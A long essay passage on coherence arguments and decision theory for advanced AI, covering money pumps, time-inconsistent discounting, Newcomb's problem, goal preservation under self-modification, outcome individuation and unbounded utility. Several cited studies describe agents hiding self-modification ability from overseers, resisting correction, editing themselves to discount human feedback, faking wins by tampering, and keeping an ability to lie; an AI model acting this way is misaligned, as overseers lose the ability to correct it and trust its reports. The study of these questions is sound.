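Suppose the agent keeps its preferences for A over B and for B over C. Transitivity then requires it to prefer A to C, the reverse of its current preference. Bales imagines an AI system with the original cyclic preferences shaping its successor's training. If it makes the successor transitive in this way, the successor will pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so by the original system's standards the successor is spending resources to make things worse.

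The same problem arises if the agent reverses a different preference. It could instead become indifferent among all three options, and then it would never pay for a swap. But it would then accept a penny to trade C for A, and by its present preferences, keeping C may be worth more than a penny.

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on which choices the agent expects to face. If it expects to meet the trader who charges it one unit and leaves it with A, ranking A above B and B above C saves it that unit. If it expects only choices between A and C, the same repair saves nothing and gives it the wrong result every time.

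The agent also has to choose a ranking of A, B and C for its successor. This is as hard as choosing a plan to bind itself to, because whichever option the successor would pick, the agent prefers one of the other two.

Bales notes that the argument assumes the system cares about what happens regardless of who brings it about. A system that cares only about its own holdings needn't mind what a separate successor buys. This point applies less to an agent that edits itself, since it will be the one paying. Bales also isn't sure that AI systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation, though early writers on the subject often assumed they would.

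A more basic question is why an incoherent agent should want to become coherent. The diner with circular preferences over pizza toppings makes three swaps and ends up with the same slice and a penny less, but each swap was an improvement by the diner's own standards. It is unclear why the diner should treat the lost penny as a reason to change those preferences without treating the three improvements as a reason to keep them.

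The same doubt arises for someone who values an apple at $1 in some trades and $2 in others. This person would consider it fair to sell two apples for $4 and then buy four apples with the money. Two apples therefore seem to be worth the same as four, and a $2 loaf of bread is worth both one apple and two. If enough judgments are linked in this way, they imply that everything is equally good. The person could then justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

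This doubt seems to go too far. Chaining the judgments together requires transitivity, which the diner's preferences lack. In a direct comparison, the diner prefers the slice and the penny to the slice alone, and can see before the first swap that the trades will end with the slice alone. But the doubt does show that this preference conflicts with several others, and that calling the result a loss gives it priority over them.

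A better reason to expect coherence is that agents may find it easier to stay coherent than to become coherent. An agent with coherent preferences will normally reject an edit that would make them cyclic, because the edited agent would sometimes pay for things the present one doesn't want. Incoherent agents might become more or less coherent over time, but any that became fully coherent would tend to stay that way.

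### Discounting that shifts as the date approaches

Some inconsistent agents can make themselves consistent without giving up anything they now want. Suppose an agent must choose between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, and it values each payment at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days.

| Seen from | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 | $110 |
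| Day 21 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 | Neither |
| Day 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |

The agent changes its mind after day 21 without having learned anything, which is the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out that such an agent breaks none of the rules economists normally use to define rationality, since its preferences at any one moment can be complete and transitive.

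It does make the agent exploitable. Let it hold a claim to the $110, and suppose a trader plans to offer $100 in exchange for the claim on day 30. A sophisticated agent knows on day 0 that it would accept, so it will pay up to 21 cents to keep the trader away. It could have kept the claim for free by refusing both offers. (If the agent could borrow and lend at a fixed rate of interest, it would value money at that rate instead, as Miller and Yampolskiy explain. The dollars here stand for something it can't borrow against.)

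Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced the problem to what the weights depend on. Someone may give a certain weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because the date is some distance away, or because it is their birthday. Weight that depends on distance changes as the date approaches, but weight that depends on the calendar doesn't. If the weights depend only on distance, a later self will always confirm the earlier plan only if one extra day of delay reduces a payment's weight by the same proportion at every distance. Writing λ(s) for the weight on something s days away, this means

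$$\frac{\lambda(s+1)}{\lambda(s)} = k \ \text{ for every } s, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda(s) = k^{s}.$$

This is exponential discounting. In the example, the ratio is 31/32 when the first payment is 30 days away, but only 1/2 when it is due.

Strotz did not consider people plainly irrational for having plans that conflict over time, as long as they allow for the conflict by binding themselves or by sophisticated choice. A naive chooser, who does not allow for it, will typically become a spendthrift.

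An agent that can edit itself can also replace the delay with the date on day 0, so that a payment on day *t* always has the weight 1/(1 + *t*), whatever day the agent considers it. On day 30 it will still be comparing 100/31 with 110/32, so it will wait for the $110. Miller and Yampolskiy write the new weight as 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *t* is now the delay from the present and *m* is the time since the rewrite.

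This removes the inconsistency without producing exponential discounting. On day 0, a day's delay halves a payment's value to the agent. On day 30 it reduces the value by about 3%, and on day 100 by about 1%. The agent becomes steadily more patient, as it wanted to on day 0. Strotz's result doesn't rule this out, because the weights now depend on the calendar date, as the weight on a birthday does.

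Unlike repairing a cycle, the rewrite gives the agent all of its favourite plan. But its favourite plan depends on the day it rewrites itself. If the agent waits until day 25, it will compare 100/6, or about 16.7, with 110/7, or about 15.7, and lock in a preference for the $100. Two copies of the same agent could disagree permanently because one rewrote itself a few weeks before the other.

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an artificial agent might not make this change, at least at first. Its designers may have prevented it. It may dislike altering its own preferences. It may have other ways to make its later self defer to the old plan, such as leaving that self less intelligent or less well informed. It may want to hide the ability from the people in charge of it. Because the universe is expanding, spending even a few nanoseconds on the rewrite could put some resources permanently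 out of reach. Finally, it may have no fixed measure of elapsed time, because clocks run slower at high speeds and near black holes. A copy of the agent sent to another solar system might return having experienced less time, and so favour different trade-offs.

The agent has reasons to delay, but it also has a deadline. In the example, it must act before day 21, because by then it will no longer want the change it wanted on day 0. The problem with clocks seems less serious, since the agent could tie its weights to one agreed calendar instead of its own elapsed time.

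### What would a causal decision theorist turn itself into?

The timing of a rewrite also matters when an agent changes how it decides. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

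A causal decision theorist considers only what each choice would cause. Since choosing can't change what is already in the opaque box, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than it would have from the opaque box alone. An evidential decision theorist treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor did, and takes one box. The blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes as rational, while granting that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million dollars.

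Suppose a causal decision theorist learns on Monday that it will face this problem on Friday. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has not yet examined the agent.

| Monday's decision | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Rewrite itself to take one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Stay as it is and take both | 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 |

Rewriting itself on Monday would affect what the predictor finds, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to do it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) likewise says that a causal decision theorist would overwrite its source code to avoid using causal decision theory in this problem, but would take both boxes if it faced the choice without rewriting itself first.

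But the agent has no reason to start taking one box in every case. If the predictor examined the agent on Sunday, nothing done on Monday can change what is in the box, and a successor that took only one box would give up $1,000. By the agent's standards on Monday, the best successor therefore takes one box if the predictor's examination came after the rewrite and both if it came before, even when the boxes, the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are the same.

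In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares propose a theory without this cut-off. Roughly, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed, including in the predictor's model, so it takes one box no matter when the prediction was made. A causal decision theorist wouldn't adopt this theory in full, because by causal reasoning it gives up $1,000 whenever the prediction was made before the theory was adopted.

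Revising causal decision theory itself does not easily remove the cut-off either. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers a version in which the agent follows the policy it would have committed to before its first decision. On Thursday someone asks the agent whether it wants a peppermint. On Friday the predictor scans the agent, and on Saturday the agent chooses whether to take one box or both. Before Thursday's decision, it would have committed to taking one box, so it takes one. Without the peppermint offer, its first decision would have come after the scan, and it could have taken both.

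### Extracting money from a causal decision theorist

In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist wins less than it could have but doesn't lose any money. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which it voluntarily hands money over. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

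Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3. The seller therefore expects to gain 25 cents on the sale, and the buyer would do better not to buy.

A causal decision theorist reasons differently. It has some probability for each of the seller's possible predictions, namely that it would take neither box, the first box or the second. Call these probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂. The first box contains money unless she predicted that the buyer would take it, so the chances of finding money are

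$$P(\text{box 1 full}) = p_0 + p_2, \qquad P(\text{box 2 full}) = p_0 + p_1.$$

These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is a half or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, and the buyer buys it for $1. After paying, the buyer treats its own choice as evidence, concludes that the box is probably empty and regrets the purchase.

The seller can turn this into a certain loss by adding an offer. She makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer treats its own choice on Tuesday like any other event it can predict. It foresees that it will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

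The ability to rewrite itself helps the buyer only if it comes early enough.

| When the buyer can rewrite itself | What it does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Before Sunday's prediction | Arranges to buy nothing | $0 |
| On Monday | Refuses to pay 20 cents and arranges to buy a box | −$0.25 |
| Never | Pays 20 cents to cancel the offer | −$0.20 |

On Monday the prediction is already in place, so causal reasoning again favours buying a box. If the buyer rewrites itself then, it avoids the certain loss but ends up worse off on average, provided the seller accounted for the rewrite in her prediction.

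The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice better than a coin toss would, because the buyer will always take one of the boxes. This answers a defender of causal decision theory who might object that nobody can predict a buyer well enough. If the seller were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3 and still make more than 5 cents per sale on average. She could also predict a computer program perfectly if she had its code and it used no randomness. A buyer could choose at random, but the seller could threaten to empty both boxes if she sees it toss a coin.

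The defender could also point out that most decision theorists tolerate the change of mind in Newcomb's problem. But there the predictor looks at the agent between the two decisions, and after that the agent can no longer affect what goes in the box. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer disagrees with itself only because it treats its present choice differently from its later ones.

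Evidential decision theory has inconsistencies too. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, then before it looks, an evidential decision theorist will want to commit to taking only one, but it will take both once it can see the money. Abram Demski, who devised a related scheme, concluded that both theories are dynamically inconsistent but that only causal decision theory can be exploited in this way. He wasn't sure how much this should count against causal decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their own case devastating for the orthodox version of it. They mention a possible repair, which is to judge each option by the least favourable of a range of probabilities. A buyer that did this would refuse both boxes from the seller but could still take both of Newcomb's.

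### When does an agent keep its goals?

Omohundro predicted that capable systems would protect their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later self still wants it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent does this depends on how it evaluates the future. In the paper's model, the agent acts at each step and also chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step.

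| Type of agent | Judges later events by | Assumes later choices will follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its present or its later policy | Wants to change its goals so that everything scores full marks |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Doesn't care whether it rewrites itself, so may do so badly by accident |
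| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its later policy | Makes only changes that leave its choices as good by its present standards |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface. The program finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to the maximum whatever happens. A hedonistic program submits the command. A realistic program foresees that its later self would no longer bother to win, and so would win fewer games, and it leaves its goals alone. (It might still tamper with the board to report false wins, because that changes what it observes and leaves its goals intact.)

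The proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose the agent chooses optimally by its original utility function and considers a successor that would choose worse after some possible observation. Every possible observation has positive probability in this model, so the successor has lower expected value than one that always chooses optimally, and the agent won't select it. The agent may still make harmless edits, such as those that speed up its calculations.

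The model uses exponential discounting and assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the rewriting. Without those assumptions, an agent that judges by its present standards can favour a change. The hyperbolic discounter rewrote its weights because of what it wanted on day 0, and the causal decision theorist rewrote itself because a predictor would respond to the change.

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she works towards her goal on the first day, and on the second she no longer has it. So she never seems to neglect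 a goal she has.

In an online discussion of the timing problem, a critic argued that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and has to press the button to get one. Southan answered that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid people from setting themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have.

If Marian wants to paint only for as long as she feels like it, she loses nothing by letting the feeling go. But if she wants the wall to be blue, she has chosen the option that leaves it unpainted. The critic seems to be right about agents of the second kind. Expected utility theory usually describes such agents, because they rank outcomes and not just their own success at whatever they happen to be pursuing.

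Small mistakes are a more serious threat to stable goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extend the model to agents whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to a small amount ε. If the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies future earnings by γ for every step of delay, its worst possible loss at step *t*, measured from that step onwards, is

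$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The loss can grow exponentially because discounting makes distant damage look small. An edit that will do great harm in a thousand steps may barely lower the value the agent calculates today, so an agent with a small tolerance for error may accept it. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the worst possible loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.5 at step 500. By about step 920 it reaches 100, which is everything the agent could still have earned.

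This is a worst-case bound, and it doesn't imply that typical agents will deteriorate so far. Tětek and colleagues also find that an agent that optimizes perfectly, but has a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor, can lose no more with the power to rewrite itself than without it. Still, the worst-case result weakens the suggestion that agents which drift into coherence will stay coherent, because an agent that is slightly careless about its edits could drift out again.

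Keeping a goal can also be bad for the people who set it. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a less visible version of this problem. A system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might gradually edit itself to give the corrections less weight, while still performing well and accepting feedback.

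### Changing goals to influence others

Omohundro allowed for an exception to goal preservation when an agent deals with other agents. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine vulnerable to blackmail. If the machine visibly changes itself so that it hates giving in, blackmailers may leave it alone, and it will then do better by its original standards.

Pretending to have changed its goals won't help an agent if others respond to the goals themselves. Suppose a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it starts to value something else. If the agent only pretended, the villain would see that its goals hadn't changed. So an agent has this reason to change its goals only when other agents are strong enough to matter and can see at least part of what it wants.

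Bargaining offers many opportunities to gain by changing one's own preferences. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and will get nothing if they can't agree. If one visibly makes itself prefer nothing to any share below $80, the other does best to accept $20. If both do this, neither gets anything. A machine that wants paperclips might also benefit from having enemies. It could make itself detest green paperclips and let everyone know, so that its enemies would produce them out of spite. Its new self would suffer, but there would be more paperclips, as its old self wanted.

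An agent can make a promise more credible by changing its goals so that it wants to keep it. If the farmer who was moving to Florida could have made himself visibly averse to breaking promises, his neighbour would have had a reason to help him. A contract or a fixed plan could also make a single promise credible, but a change of goals also covers situations that nobody foresaw.

Being unable to lie can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose a machine is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves strong castles alone, destroys weak ones and raids the surrounding fields when it can't tell which kind it faces. If everyone knows that the machine can lie, the attacker ignores its reports and always raids the fields. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal a weak one. It then escapes harm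 half the time and loses the castle the other half. If a raid does little damage, the machine is better off keeping its ability to lie.

A series of such changes can produce an outcome that the original agent would have hated. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and each changes its goals to value both equally because it expects to gain by its original standards. Then they meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because they calculate that peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The first machine approved each change by the goals it had at the time, but it now works against paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

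When it made the first change, it could have protected itself by also adding a rule against any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But if the stronger machine made its threat anyway, the rule would mean war. The machine that wanted thumbtacks might therefore refuse an ally with such a rule, unless it expected the stronger machine to see the rule in advance and not make the threat.

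## Do the requirements restrict what an agent wants, or only how its preferences fit together?

A machine can satisfy all four axioms whether it wants paperclips or thumbtacks, so people usually say that the axioms limit only how preferences fit together. But to check whether an agent's preferences fit together, we must first decide which outcomes count as the same, and it is hard to do that without restricting what the agent may care about.

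### Three pennies for the same apple

Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may care about when it has each item, so it may not be a victim of the classic money pump, though it looks like one. Suppose it values the items as follows, in pennies.

| | Apple | Banana | Carrot |
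|---|---|---|---|
| After the first offer | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| After the second offer | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After the third offer | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Making all three swaps gives the agent fruit worth 15 pennies for 3 pennies, a net gain of 12. Keeping the apple throughout is worth 5, and stopping after one or two swaps is worth 4 or 8 respectively. So the agent is maximizing expected utility and has no reason to regret the 3 pennies.

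A similar method fits a utility function to any behaviour. It assigns some utility to each action the agent takes and none to the alternatives. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that we therefore can't infer from coherence that a machine will pursue goals in any ordinary sense. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that ranks twitching first. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the point to whole histories, arguing that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

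Knowing what the agent would do in other situations seems to help. Suppose someone offered it a carrot for a banana at the third step instead of the second. An agent with circular preferences would pay for the swap, but the agent in the table would not. When a critic made this kind of point, Shah agreed that expected utility theory is not empty once someone specifies everything a system would do.

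He may have conceded too much. Suppose an agent loses one unit of utility whenever it departs from its program, and loses nothing otherwise. Following the program is then a best choice in every situation the agent could meet. Such a utility function exists for any program, so if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, the theory is empty even when the agent's behaviour is completely known.

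Bales concludes that we can't predict anything from expected utility maximization without some limit on the utility functions an agent might have. We also need some limit on its beliefs, because an agent that cares only about money might make the same three swaps if it expects a stranger to reward it for each one. Bales suggests looking for limits in what present training methods produce, or arguing that capable agents will tend to have simple utility functions. Both approaches require some knowledge of what the agent wants, which the coherence argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

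### States or histories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between the axioms and the coherence argument. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment over mutually exclusive outcomes, whereas the coherence argument concerns behaviour observed over time. Anyone making the argument therefore has to specify what counts as an outcome.

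They might be *states*, meaning snapshots of the world at an instant. Omohundro's traveller, in Ngo's version, pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return. Let $V$ be the value of being in a city and then acting as well as possible. If the traveller could have stayed put each time, the three journeys require

$$V(\text{San Jose}) - 50 \ge V(\text{San Francisco}),$$
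$$V(\text{Berkeley}) - 50 \ge V(\text{San Jose}),$$
$$V(\text{San Francisco}) - 50 \ge V(\text{Berkeley}).$$

Adding these gives −150 ≥ 0, so no fixed values for the three cities can justify the trip.

The outcomes might instead be *histories*, meaning whole courses of events. Then the traveller may like going round in circles, and no set of choices can be incoherent. No theorem requires an agent to assign utilities to states rather than to histories.

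If rationality required preferences to be over states of the world, many ordinary goals would also count as irrational. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether this has happened, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. A musician might want to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who care about duty or virtue are also better described as having preferences over histories, and that almost everyone cares about these to some extent.

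Even on the first reading, the traveller is inconsistent only if we ignore some differences. After the trip, the traveller is slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the journey, so they are not in quite the same state as when they started. People often ignore such differences. For example, we call someone inconsistent if they refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, although accepting the second offer leaves them with both an ice cream and the memory of having refused one. The axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about that memory.

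Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions but still supported the argument overall. The point about the traveller's memories hardly depends on the definitions.

A defender of the coherence argument can answer that even if every system is efficient by some invented standard, not every system efficiently uses money, energy or other things that people care about. This answer gives the argument some content, but it assumes that the agent wants those resources for something else. An agent that enjoys circular journeys may be spending its money exactly as it wishes.

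### Which differences may an agent care about?

Redescribing the outcomes is often the right thing to do. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) retells Amartya Sen's example of a guest whose host offers a choice of two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, a small apple over a big one. These choices form a cycle only if the descriptions of the outcomes leave out that taking the bigger of two apples is rude.

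Maurice, whose holiday preferences also run in a circle, has a similar explanation. Rome bores him, so he would rather stay at home. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome. But he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, so he would rather go. If we split staying at home into two outcomes, his preferences form a single ranking:

$$\text{home, having refused Rome} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountains} \succ \text{home, having refused the mountains}.$$

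John Broome, who devised the Maurice example, asks how far this splitting of outcomes can go. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates the problem with an investor named Herb. Herb's only aim is a higher return, yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He explains that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. His preferences become transitive if we treat "Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer" and "Fiat when it is not" as different outcomes. The same move works on any cycle, so transitivity rules out nothing if every such split is allowed.

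Broome offers two remedies, with much the same effect. We can count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can count them as different but require the agent to be indifferent between them when nothing justifies a preference. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, that makes staying at home worse, so Maurice's preferences are allowed.

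Both remedies imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with the agent's other preferences. Humeans deny this, following David Hume, who held that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans think a preference can be criticized only if it rests on a false belief or is inconsistent with other preferences. Broome concludes that they must either accept that transitivity is empty or give up their view. Gustafsson's rule for counting outcomes resembles Broome's, so his money pumps also rely on a limit on what an agent can rationally prefer.

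James Dreier tried to defend the Humean view in *Rational preference* (1996). According to Mamou, Dreier would ask Maurice about a choice that nobody could offer him, between mountaineering and staying at home having refused Rome. If Maurice prefers to stay at home, he does draw the distinction. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are irrational. The test depends on what Maurice cares about, so nobody has to decide what is worth caring about.

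Mamou objects that the test can be applied to the wrong outcome. Mauricette has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice, but because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Rome is therefore the outcome that needs splitting in her case, so she may fail a test about staying at home. Dreier could apply the test to every outcome in every pairing, but Mamou thinks this puts too much of the burden of proof on the agent. That burden seems fair for someone whose choices look inconsistent. Mamou would instead say that decision theory starts from a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate.

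Filipović finds such answers too permissive, but thinks Broome's remedy has a problem too. Suppose Maurice says that if he stayed home after refusing to climb a mountain, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly. To know whether this justifies splitting the outcome, we must already know whether he can rationally care about feeling silly. Filipović suggests that theorists stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some domains but not others.

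The Humean still seems to have a good answer about Herb. If Herb cares only about returns, his choices conflict with his own aim, and treating "Fiat" as two different options misdescribes him. If he does care what else was on offer, his preferences are odd but consistent. So transitivity does restrict agents, given the distinctions they draw. But an observer who doesn't know those distinctions can't tell from the choices alone whether an agent has violated transitivity.

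### Pain on Tuesdays

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Humeans make a parallel claim about rationality. The standard test case for that claim comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

A man cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. The blog post *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) calls such a preference irrational because it is ad hoc and discriminates arbitrarily.

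Parfit's man also has a formal problem, because his preferences are dynamically inconsistent, like those of the hyperbolic discounter. Suppose he has an appointment for a mildly painful treatment on Wednesday. On Monday he would pay a dollar to replace it with an agonizing operation on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay another dollar to change it back, leaving him with his original appointment and $2 less.

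To test the Humean view that rationality restricts only how preferences fit together, we need an agent whose preferences are strange but don't change over time. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025) describes Garfield, who minds pain more on Mondays than on other days, whether the pain is past, present or future. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels the same to him on both days. He never changes his mind, so a trader can't exploit him, and if he is irrational, the axioms can't explain why.

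Parfit's explanation was that such a concern draws an arbitrary line. Podgorski develops this into the argument that a rational agent ignores differences that give no reason for a preference, and that the day of the week gives no such reason. The argument needs more than the fact that the date doesn't change how the pain feels. Whose pain it is doesn't change how it feels either, yet it seems reasonable to mind your own child's pain more than a stranger's. The argument also doesn't rule out preferring chocolate to vanilla, because liking the taste is a reason.

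A Humean will reply that there are no reasons for basic preferences. Podgorski doesn't try to settle that dispute, but disagrees with the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, who treats the ban on arbitrary preferences as an elementary requirement of consistency. Podgorski seems right, because preferring apples to oranges for no reason may be a fault, but it is a different fault from the inconsistency of preferring apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples.

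The charge of arbitrariness could also apply to common preferences. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared indifference to future Tuesdays with the common habit of postponing an ordeal while knowing that the delay will make it worse. He thought the fact that the ordeal would come later was no reason at all to postpone it.

Sharon Street defends the man by imagining him in more detail. Her character Indy has the same attitude to Tuesdays every day of the week, including Tuesdays. When he is in pain on a Tuesday, he is detached from it, like a monk walking on hot coals, so he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. It then seems quite sensible for him to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays.

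Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, replies that Indy is responding to a change in his experience rather than to the date. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, after a machine makes him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

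This argument defeats Street's attempt to make the preference look reasonable, but a Humean can still accept that the preference is bizarre and deny that it is irrational, because the argument ultimately rests on an intuition about Indy's second answer.

This disagreement may not matter for forecasting what advanced agents will want. Bostrom discussed Parfit's man and pointed out that he could be excellent at prediction, planning and choosing means to his ends, even if full rationality requires something more. Ignoring one day's pain wouldn't make him worse at chess or chemistry, so the case gives no reason to expect capable machines to avoid strange goals.

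### Goals with no upper limit

The limits considered so far on what an agent can want came from outside the axioms. A ban on unbounded utility is a better candidate for a limit that comes only from how preferences must fit together. An agent's utility is unbounded if, however good an outcome is, some other outcome is at least twice as good. For example, an agent that values every extra paperclip equally has unbounded utility if there is no limit to how many paperclips there could be.

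The St Petersburg gamble, which dates from the eighteenth century, shows the difficulty. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and if this takes $n$ tosses, the agent wins a prize worth $2^n$ units of utility. The expected utility is

$$\tfrac12(2) + \tfrac14(4) + \tfrac18(8) + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots,$$

which is infinite. The agent would therefore rather have the gamble than any prize the gamble could give it.

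Suppose the agent plays and wins 8 units. A trader offers to exchange the prize for a fresh gamble, for a fee of one unit. The agent accepts, as it would have done whatever it had won. So it is certain to end up with a fresh gamble minus one unit, when it could have kept an identical gamble for free. If it foresees this, it will pay half a unit at the start to keep the trader away. This scheme takes only one offer, unlike the earlier one, in which a trader offered dollar after dollar in an endless series of choices.

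In *Infinite Prospects* (2021), Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs trace such losses to the lack of any possible outcome exactly as good as the gamble. Agents with these preferences violate a version of independence that covers infinitely many possibilities, so they choose dominated strategies and pay to avoid information.

A defender of unbounded utility might say that a gamble with infinite expected utility has no definite value, so the agent needn't prefer it to every prize. In 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an argument that avoids this reply by comparing only ordinary gambles. In one version, prize $n$ is worth $3^n$ units, and the agent wins it with probability $1/2^n$. Whichever prize it wins, the agent may swap that prize for a coin toss between the next prize up and nothing. The toss is always better, because half of $3^{n+1}$ is 1.5 times $3^n$.

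| | Nothing | Prize 1 | Prize 2 | Prize 3 | Prize 4 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its prize | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16, … |
| Always swaps | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16, … |

Each swap gives the agent something better than it had. But if the agent always swaps, the gamble stays the same except that a one-in-two chance of prize 1 becomes a one-in-two chance of nothing. So the agent can't hold both that a gamble gets better when every prize is replaced by something better and that it gets worse when one prize is replaced by nothing.

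One reply is to reject the first of these principles where the number of possible prizes is infinite. The money pumps for the four axioms don't rely on it. Bales considers only prospects with finitely many outcomes and finite sequences of decisions, which suits a model of a real machine. The conflict arises only when there is no top prize. If the prizes stopped at number 20, swapping would lose the agent 1.5 units on average by removing prize 1, but would add a chance of about one in two million of prize 21, worth nearly 5,000 units on average.

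An agent can face this problem without meeting a trader with unlimited wealth. It only needs to give some probability to each of infinitely many possible sizes of its future, with the probabilities falling more slowly than the values rise. A machine that wasn't certain of an upper limit on the number of paperclips could easily have such beliefs.

The other reply is to put a ceiling on utility. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's axioms, which cover acts with infinitely many possible results, already require one. A ceiling has a drawback in finite cases. Suppose $n$ years of good life have utility $1 - e^{-n/1000}$. An agent certain of 10,000 good years has a utility of about 0.999955, and a longer life could add at most about 0.000045. The agent would therefore refuse a one in 20,000 risk of immediate death in exchange for a longer life, however long.

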